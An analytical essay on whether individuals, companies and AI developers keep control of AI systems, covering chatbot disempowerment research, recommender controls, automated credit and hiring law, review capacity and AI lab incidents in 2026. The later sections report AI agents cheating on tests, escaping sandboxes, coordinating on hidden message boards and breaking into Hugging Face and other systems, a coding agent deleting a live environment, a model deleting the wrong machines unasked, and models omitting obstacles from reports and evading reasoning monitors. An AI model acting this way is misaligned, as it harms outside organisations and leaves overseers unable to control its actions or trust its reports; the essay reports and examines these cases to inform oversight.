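Losing a skill matters less when its replacement is reliably available and its mistakes are easy to notice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, and doesn't count her as disempowered. GPS is nearly always available, and a driver soon notices if it has sent him to the wrong town. But a doctor gets no signal when she and the AI both miss a growth. And if the measured decline in Poland was real, patients whose appointments fell on days without AI had no replacement for the skill their doctors had lost. Had the clinics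 used AI for everyone, the case that the loss was harmless would be much stronger, because a review of 44 trials that Zhou cites found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without.

### Handing over personal judgement

Other users hand over decisions that depend on what they believe and care about. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, studied this in 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. An interaction disempowers her if it moves her in any of these directions.

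Transcripts rarely reveal what someone really values, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, which they divided into three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential*: for example, the chatbot confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against her.
- *Value judgement distortion potential*: the user lets the chatbot settle moral questions, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
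- *Action distortion potential*: the user delegates actions that express her values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. When the researchers included moderate cases of any kind, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent in software development, which made up some 40 per cent of use. They found signs of actual harm in even fewer conversations, 0.048 per cent for distorted beliefs and 0.018 per cent for actions. Some users regretted sending messages the chatbot had drafted; a typical comment was "it wasn't me".

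These rates are rough. Claude classified the conversations, and it agreed with human raters to within one step on a four-step scale more than 95 per cent of the time, so it could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones. The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who acted on bad advice and never came back to complain. The researchers therefore regard their figures for actual harm as a likely lower bound. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, the rate of potential disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who leaves ratings may also have changed.

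People choose these tools and can stop using them at any time, which is a good reason to think they remain in control when they can judge the results, as a programmer can by checking whether the code she asked for runs. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deferring to someone isn't disempowering in itself, since a person may sensibly follow her doctor's advice. But the freedom to leave is weaker evidence of control when someone is losing touch with reality, because she has no reason to leave. Users approved of conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than average, including those in which they had apparently adopted false beliefs. Approval fell below average only where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included expressions of regret.

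### Whether "Not interested" works

TikTok's For You page chooses videos largely from what a person watches, without needing instructions, and offers buttons for correcting its choices. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether the buttons work by running automated accounts on simulated phones. They also found a way to copy an account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could treat identical "users" differently and compare what TikTok showed them.

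The accounts first watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting. Within 200 videos, the chosen topic made up between 38 and 45 per cent of the feed. Betting made up 1.5 per cent of the feed of an account that had shown no interests. In a first test with cooking, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got 30.5 per cent cooking videos, accounts that skipped them got 16 per cent, and accounts that marked them "Not interested" got 4.75 per cent, close to the share in a new user's feed.

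The "Not interested" button works, at least for users who find it by opening the share menu or pressing and holding on the video, but its effect doesn't always last. When accounts that had been skipping a topic began to watch it again, its videos came back in all five runs for cooking, four of five for fitness and two of five for betting. The videos also came back for some accounts that had used "Not interested", but less often.

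A feed that responds to what people watch works well for someone who has rediscovered cooking, but not for a gambler who wants to stop. One bad evening of watching betting videos may outweigh the 200 videos during which he asked not to see them. He could delete the app, and many people could do so without losing much, but he would find it harder if all his friends and customers used it.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023), an older audit, found similarly mixed results. It used data from August 2022, and the site may have changed since. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88 per cent of unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but no method had much effect on the suggestions beside a video already playing. In the accompanying survey of 300 American adults, 44 per cent didn't know the button existed.

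### What a rejected borrower can find out

A borrower can't retrain a lender's model herself, but she has some legal rights, most of which apply after the decision. In the United States, a lender that turns her down must give her the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. She can also see her credit file and dispute errors in it, which may be enough if the file still lists a debt she has repaid. If the file is accurate but the model is inaccurate for people like her, she can do little except apply elsewhere, because American credit law doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision.

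European law gives people stronger rights on paper. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use.

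Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a lender automatically rejects scores below 600 and sends slightly higher ones to an underwriter, the article covers an applicant with 590. It doesn't seem to cover an applicant with 610 whom the underwriter rejects after a glance at the score.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If the Court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank couldn't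 explain the score and SCHUFA would not have counted as the decision-maker.

In a second case in February 2025, the Court ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court said she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the procedure had used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. It suggested that companies tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. A borrower who learns that she would have passed with €3,000 less card debt can act on that. If a company claims the details are a trade secret, it must show them to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

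The SCHUFA judgment helps applicants most when a credit score almost entirely determines the lender's decision. A lender can still say that its underwriters weigh the score against other factors, and an applicant will have trouble proving otherwise. She also can't easily refuse to be scored if all the lenders she needs ask for a score.

### Job applicants and drivers

Job applicants usually know less than borrowers, because an employer that rejects them often gives no reason. If a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the applicants further down have a good argument after the SCHUFA ruling that the ranking was the decision, but they can make it only if they know there was a ranking.

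New York City requires employers to tell candidates about certain automated hiring tools and to publish yearly bias audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who sees no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer uses hiring software.

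Applicants can also sue for discrimination, but this is slow. Derek Mobley, an American over 40, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through employers that use software from Workday, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, and in May 2025 a judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination claim. Workday denies the claim and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

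Software offers jobs to people who work through an app, sets their pay and can block their accounts. Several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud went to court in Amsterdam to find out why. In 2021 the district court accepted Uber's account that staff had reviewed the cases. In 2023 the court of appeal found the human involvement little more than symbolic and ordered Uber to explain the decisions. The drivers had to spend years in court over whether anyone had looked at their cases, which only Uber could know. They were free to drive for someone else, but drivers who switch lose the ratings they have spent years earning.

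An EU directive on platform work, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires that a human take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and answer a request for review within two weeks. The directive doesn't by itself guarantee that the human will do more than the staff in the Uber case did.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

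The right to contest a decision does little good if nobody considers the objection. Until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits and demanded the money back. It often demanded tens of thousands of euros, because it applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid her own €500 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Families lost their homes, and some marriages broke up.

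From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to select applications for checking. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but received no information about the reasons for their scores.

Parents could object and appeal throughout, and many did. The authority often didn't tell them what they had done wrong, so they sent in more documents without knowing which one was missing. Some waited years for an answer. Those who reached the highest administrative court lost there too, because the court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of a group of about 300 families whose payments it had stopped three years earlier. A parliamentary inquiry called the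 affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

AI was only partly to blame for all this. Officials chose some of the targets themselves, including those 300 families, who had used a childminding agency that the authority suspected of fraud. The repayment rule came from the authority's reading of the law, and judges endorsed it. Without the model, different parents might have come under suspicion, but they would have faced the same demands and the same courts. It was already hard to establish why a particular family was under suspicion, and the model made it harder. Parents also can't avoid such decisions by leaving, because they can't take their claims to another tax authority.

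### Did individuals ever control banks and employers?

Individuals didn't lose control when software took over decisions such as whether to grant a loan, because they had never controlled the people who used to make them. A bank manager in 1960 could refuse a loan because he disliked the applicant's accent, and he didn't have to give a reason. Software that ignores accents may treat that applicant better, and the law now entitles her to an explanation.

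This is a good reply for people whom the old system excluded, and for decisions where the law requires reasons. It is weaker when the concern is a person's control over her own goals, which is what matters on Chin and colleagues' definition. Her goal is to get a loan or a job from any lender or employer, and when managers made these decisions, her best response to an unreasonable one was to try another. Suppose five employers each wrongly screen out a suitable applicant one time in five. All five will reject her about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they all use the same software with the same settings.

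## Do companies control the AI systems they put to work?

Companies that use AI systems rarely lose the right to correct or stop them, but they can lose the ability to tell when they should, or the staff they would need to manage without them. An employer that screens applicants with software, for example, has full formal authority over it. The employer chose the product, set the criteria and can cancel the contract. But if the software wrongly rejects one suitable applicant in five, the employer loses good staff and may never find out, because it can't see how the rejected applicants would have performed.

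### How many mistakes get past three reviewers

Suppose an online retailer's AI agents decide 2,000 refund claims a day and get 1 per cent of them wrong. Three employees each check 100 randomly chosen decisions a day, which together cover 15 per cent of the total. Even if they recognise every mistake they see, they miss about 17 of the day's 20. If the retailer doubles the agents' workload without hiring anyone, coverage falls to 7.5 per cent and the reviewers miss about 37 of 40 mistakes. Checking every decision at the original volume would take 20 reviewers.

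The same three people do much better if they can pick out the risky cases. Say 300 claims a day are unusually large or involve unusual products, and these contain 16 of the 20 mistakes. If the reviewers check only those claims, they see 16 mistakes and miss four. This works only if the mistakes are where the retailer expects them. If the agents misread the returns policy for ordinary shoes, they will make mistakes on claims that nobody considers risky.

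Random checks, by contrast, let reviewers measure the error rate. If they check 300 random cases a day, they should find about three mistakes. If the rate doubled, they would probably notice within a week, and the retailer could pause the agents or rewrite their instructions. A sensible compromise might be to check 250 risky cases and 50 random ones each day, though with so few random checks, a doubling could take a month to notice.

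A company that leaves 85 per cent of its AI agents' decisions unchecked may still control them. Few companies ever checked everything their human staff did. But human staff tend to misunderstand a policy in different ways, while agents that share a model and instructions can all make the same mistake. Such a mistake is easy to correct once someone finds it, but expensive if it affects a kind of claim that nobody samples for review.

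### When reviewers trust the system too much

These sums assume perfect reviewers, but real ones are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and overlook what it fails to flag. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while those without it missed 3 per cent. When the computer's recommendation contradicted the instruments, the students using it followed the recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

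If the retailer's reviewers also missed 40 per cent of mistakes, they would catch about ten of the 16 in the risky pile. Employees may do better than students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. The same psychologists later found that people who expected to answer for their accuracy made fewer of these errors. But a reviewer of refunds sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one, so approving without much thought will nearly always be right.

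### Why checking may fall further behind

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the gap between what AI agents produce and what people can check will widen across the whole economy. Their model gives every task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. In its simplified version, automating a task costs *i*/*K*, where *i* ranks tasks from easiest to hardest to automate and *K* stands for computing power and the knowledge that AI can draw on. Verifying the result costs *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is the wage, *t* is the time it takes for a mistake to come to light, and *S* is the reviewers' accumulated experience. The delay counts as a cost even if the check itself takes minutes, because whoever signed off remains answerable for any undiscovered error.

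A firm gives a task to AI agents when automating it costs less than paying a worker to do it. The firm can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its "verification budget", the most it would pay for a check.

Suppose a firm would pay a worker £40 for a task and spend up to £10 on checking it. An agent can match an invoice to an order for £20, and checking the match costs £2. Having an agent draft a supply contract would cost £400, and checking the contract would cost £100, since a bad clause may not cause trouble for years. At first, the firm automates only the invoices. If *K* then grows twentyfold, the agent's cost falls to £1 for an invoice and £20 for a contract, so the firm automates the contracts as well. Checking a contract still costs £100, which the firm won't pay. Contracts have entered what Catalini and colleagues call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where work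 is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

Much of this result follows from how Catalini and colleagues set up the two formulas. Computing power, *K*, lowers the cost of automating but does not appear in the cost of verifying, so more of it must extend automation and leave verification unchanged. Companies could use AI to check AI, and Catalini and colleagues accept that this would get cheaper too, but they assume that the checker and the agent share blind spots. If an agent is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the checker misses a tenth of its mistakes, one decision in 1,000 is still wrong after checking. If the checker misses eight in ten because it works much like the agent, eight in 1,000 are still wrong. They simply assume that this overlap is large, and their argument is much weaker if it is small.

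The model also assumes that experience fades unless people keep practising, either by doing the work or in simulations. In what Catalini and colleagues call the "Missing Junior Loop", agents take over the routine work that juniors used to learn from, so fewer people become experts who can check the agents. In the simplified version, halving practice eventually halves the stock of experience and doubles the cost of every check. This formula seems too pessimistic because time spent reviewing adds nothing to experience, whereas someone who investigates 16 wrong refunds a day will learn a good deal about refunds.

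The third assumption is that firms automate whenever agents are cheaper than people, even when they can't afford to check the work. That makes sense only if someone else bears much of the loss. Suppose agents put a bad clause in one more contract per hundred than people do, and each bad clause costs £50,000. The firm would expect to lose an extra £500 per contract, which no sensible owner would accept to save £20 on drafting. The model is therefore most convincing where the damage falls on customers or the public, or appears long after the manager who chose the system has left the job.

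### One company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 that each should be merging twice as many pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before someone merges it. The data covered 802 programmers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

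By April 2026, the average active programmer at the company produced 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. That figure covers the 564 programmers who were active for at least three months, and it includes the effects of company-wide changes. The researchers' main estimate of the increase associated with AI is smaller, at 1.46 times. They regard the company as close to a best case because it paid for AI tools without limits.

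The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which human reviewers wrote comments fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Because the total grew, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, so human reviewers weren't doing less work. But the number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

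The main explanation seems to be that reviewers had twice as much to read, rather than automation bias. When the researchers compared pull requests of similar size by the same programmer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, and received about 9 per cent more comments.

The company's records count against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that programmers merged drifted down from 91 to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, and the share that were "reverts", which undo an earlier change, didn't rise. Human review may have been catching little that automated review would miss. But the merge rate is a weak measure of quality once a company has loosened its checks, and reverts reflect only the faults that someone has noticed. The records therefore can't rule out a slow build-up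 of defects or of code that nobody at the company understands.

Human review of AI-assisted code is also uneven. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it. Among people who ran fleets of agents, the share of pull requests reviewed by someone else fell below 30 per cent, although colleagues had reviewed only about half of these people's work even before such tools existed. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by a person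 with AI received no outside review or comment. Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, so that figure is weaker evidence about companies.

### Amazon's outage and Air Canada's chatbot

An agent can also do damage before any reviewer sees its work. In December 2025, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, went down for 13 hours. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change the system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

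Amazon denies that AI was to blame for the outage and attributes it to user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customers contacted it about the problem. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". However, The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who spoke of at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable".

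The two accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile than Amazon implied. According to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that these changes didn't require a second person's approval. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An engineer with too much access may do no harm for years because he knows what not to touch, while an agent with the same access may delete a live system if that looks like the quickest repair. Setting permissions is part of controlling an agent, so "user error" describes how Amazon briefly lost control. Amazon still had the authority and staff to restore the service and change its rules, and the outage would be a Deviation on Stix and colleagues'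 scale.

Air Canada learned of its chatbot's mistake from a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. When Moffatt complained, a representative admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but the airline refused to pay. A tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

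That sum would hardly persuade an airline to check thousands of chatbot conversations. The ruling matters more for the principle that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers. Most customers who got a wrong answer would probably not have gone to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars, so the airline could not have reliably judged from complaints alone how often the chatbot was wrong.

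### Klarna's return to human staff

Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer-service agents. The company used mainly outside contractors for customer service, and it needed fewer of them. It had also largely stopped hiring, and its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to about 3,400 two years later.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. Its AI assistant had done well on the measures Klarna publicised, such as the number of chats and the money saved, but these were poor measures of service quality. This was a failure of goal alignment, and Klarna corrected it within about a year.

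Klarna did not go back to its old arrangement. Later in 2025, it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people. That figure is Klarna's own, and the company had reason to look efficient before its stock market listing that September. Still, its partial reversal is good evidence that a company can cut too many staff and recover. Recovery was easier for Klarna because a new employee can learn to answer questions about late payments in weeks. If a bank dismissed the last engineers who understood its thirty-year-old payment system, it might need years to replace them, which would make withdrawing the AI much harder.

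### Depending on a supplier

Even a company with excellent reviewers usually rents its AI model from a developer. The developer can raise the price, retire the version the company has tested, or refuse to supply the model at all. A lender that has spent months testing how one version reads payslips has to repeat many of those tests on the next.

A company can lose access to an AI model even if it uses the model as agreed. Cursor, a popular coding tool that offers models from several developers, nearly lost access to OpenAI's in 2026. SpaceX bought Cursor in August, and on 28 August OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* announced that OpenAI would stop supplying its models, with a proposed cutoff date of 12 November. Cursor would get no new OpenAI models in the meantime. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said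 it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to its terms because Elon Musk's other companies had broken them, but it made no complaint about Cursor's own conduct.

The cutoff never happened. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that OpenAI extended access on 12 November without setting a new cutoff date. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. It gave Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family in return for stronger protections on the models' use. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind.

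Cursor was unusually well placed to survive a cutoff. Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models handled only about 5 per cent of Cursor's user traffic, and that within hours of the announcement Anthropic promised more computing capacity for its own models on Cursor. The cutoff would have been harder for some of Cursor's users. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that they could have connected their own OpenAI accounts and paid separately, but not for features such as autocomplete and background agents. A small firm that had built its whole product on one developer's model would have had eleven weeks to rebuild it, and far less bargaining power than SpaceX.

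Using a second supplier is the obvious protection, and it gives a deployer some leverage over prices. It works only if the deployer keeps its instructions and tests up to date for both models, which can cost more than a small firm would save. A second supplier is also less useful if both models make the same mistakes, which matters more when many companies use those models.

### Limits, rollback and liability

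Unlike review, limits on what an agent may do work even when nobody is looking. If the retailer's agents can't refund more than £100 without a person's approval, the 17 mistakes that pass each day can cost it at most £1,700 in wrongful refunds. The limit doesn't help a customer whose claim for a £900 sofa the agents wrongly refuse. It also won't stop a fraudster who sends in many claims for £99, though a cap on the daily total would help. Tight limits also reduce an agent's variety, and someone has to handle the claims it can no longer settle. Finally, limits work only if the agent can't get around them, and companies can't assume this now that some agents have broken into outside systems during tests.

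Catalini and colleagues also propose that a company limit volume by deciding how much unchecked error it can tolerate and deploying no more agents than that allows. Suppose the retailer would accept five undetected mistakes a day. At an error rate of 1 per cent, it could leave 500 decisions unchecked, so with 300 random checks it could let its agents decide at most 800 claims a day instead of 2,000. Few managers would welcome that limit if their competitors' agents were deciding 2,000.

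Rollback, or restoring a system to an earlier state, works well for code and databases if the company has a backup the agent can't delete. It can't unsend an email or recover money from a fraudster. It also gets harder the longer a fault goes unnoticed, because staff and customers will have made other changes that the company wants to keep.

All of these measures cost money, and liability affects whether a company will pay for them. Take the contract that costs £100 to check, and suppose again that agents add £500 to the expected loss from bad clauses. A company that would bear only a tenth of that loss saves money by skipping the check, but if it would bear all of the loss, the check is worth paying for, provided it catches most of the bad clauses. In the model, liability raises the verification budget in this way. It works less well when victims don't know they have a claim or when the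 company couldn't pay for the damage.

Insurance can cover a loss that would ruin a small company, but it isn't always available. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies. An insurer that offers cover can require spending caps, logs and regular checks, much as a fire insurer requires sprinklers. Insurers need a record of past losses to set a sensible premium, and that record is still short for AI agents.

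## Do AI developers control the systems they build?

AI developers can stop any system that runs on their own computers, and in 2026 they did so several times. They were much worse at predicting what their systems would do and at noticing it promptly. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI didn't learn of the attack until nine days after it began. By then Hugging Face had stopped the attack and written about it publicly.

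### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and offline, but they found a way onto the internet and a place to leave each other messages. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for anything that would help them pass the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several models were involved, but an internal research model did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release that model, and it ran with fewer safeguards than the company's products have.

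The agents' attack on another company did not improve their scores. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's version did not. A developer that had asked when cheating would improve the agents' scores would not have predicted the attack.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators were two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. Their counts are approximate because they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they call often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were at most about 3.5 per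 cent of the total. The agents also influenced each other; one hesitated because it had no authorisation, then carried on when another posted "GO". For both reasons, the share of message-board users who joined the attack, 58 per cent, doesn't show how many agents would attack a stranger if they got the chance.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the tests. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name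 at the time.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and other agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the message board and decided the test could continue. In early July the agents caused an outage, and the security team rebuilt the affected service without realising what the messages meant. The agents had a new message board by 8 July. The alert that led to an investigation came on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first sighting, and concerned OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI discovered the connection to Hugging Face the next day and announced it on 21 July.

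Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios reported that the company didn't know whose model was responsible. During the attack, Hugging Face therefore had more control over the agent than its developer did.

OpenAI now has software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. The company says this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but misconduct is easier to recognise after a month of studying it. OpenAI already had similar software in July and used it on much of its training, but hadn't switched it on for these tests.

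### Breaches that took months to surface

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, so some of this went undisclosed for about three months. In one case, the model Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. Meta has also admitted that one of its models hacked real systems during testing.

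OpenAI's agents also reached Australian government websites. On 18 June an agent accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and the government heard about it 84 days later, on 10 September. That delay includes both the time OpenAI took to notice the access and the time it then took to tell anyone. A company that notices within a day but says nothing for twelve weeks has good control of its system, but fails its victims by not warning them. Both kinds of delay had the same effect on the Australian officials, who could have checked their records in June if they had known.

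Nobody has a reliable count of how often AI agents misbehave. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California, which is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing and had made 27 of these cases public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and the 80 cases were not all successful attacks. According to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September, though many of these could be harmless. The companies found many of the cases by searching old records, so the totals may depend more on how thoroughly they searched than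 on how often agents misbehave.

### Why a test rate doesn't predict ordinary use

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents 122 times with live internet access and their safeguards switched off. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions across ten of the runs (8 per cent), as Cross reported in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (2026). This rate does not predict how often agents would act without authorisation in routine work such as processing invoices.

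Safeguards alone make a large difference to these rates, so a rate means little without its set-up. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure in its security test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT. If the institute's rate fell by the same factor, it would be about one run in 1,200. This isn't a forecast, because the factor comes from a different test.

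The results also depend on the tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the July test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the problems that agents discussed on their message board. Few customers ask an agent to break into software, and fewer leave it working for days on a problem that may have no solution. Even for the institute's own tasks, 122 runs are too few for a precise estimate, and repeating the test could plausibly give anything between about 5 and 14 per cent.

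Ordinary use still isn't safe, because there is so much of it. If agents did something seriously unauthorised once in a million tasks and customers set ten million tasks a day, there would be ten such incidents daily. Milder cases already occur in more ordinary work. In a simulation based on its staff's own use, OpenAI found that when GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't find three virtual machines it had been told to delete, it deleted three others without asking.

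### Pauses, a shelved model and its successor

OpenAI's response in July was drastic once it began. It locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the company also shut down the service that ran its training environments. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended its external security evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

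OpenAI paused a second time on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models and using them internally. It resumed both on 1 October with internet access barred, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, but did not announce this until 23 October. Before resuming, it had teams of agents try to escape from its test environments. Some succeeded through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. It says it found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

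In late September OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most capable model. The company said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November.

The replacement, GPT-6.2, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, according to its system card, the safety document that OpenAI publishes with a model. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that reads its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models learn to recognise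 them. He may be right, but because OpenAI never released GPT-6.1, outsiders can't check how much GPT-6.2 improved on the behaviour that stopped the earlier model's release.

Since October, outsiders have had more access to OpenAI's systems. In a pilot review, METR and Redwood found new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't verified this. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI has agreed to let four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, study its internal models. OpenAI can still withhold material for security reasons or to protect trade secrets.

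### What the record supports

Pessimists conclude that developers can neither predict what their systems will do nor notice it in time. Ajeya Cotra, an investigator at OpenAI, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. Optimists point out that the companies found and stopped the failures, nearly all of which began in tests. The two views mostly concern different conditions of control.

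The optimists have good evidence that developers can set and reset goals. OpenAI gave up a release it had planned for October, and twice stopped training that its business depends on. The stops lasted only two weeks and 11 days, so we can learn little from them about whether a developer would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

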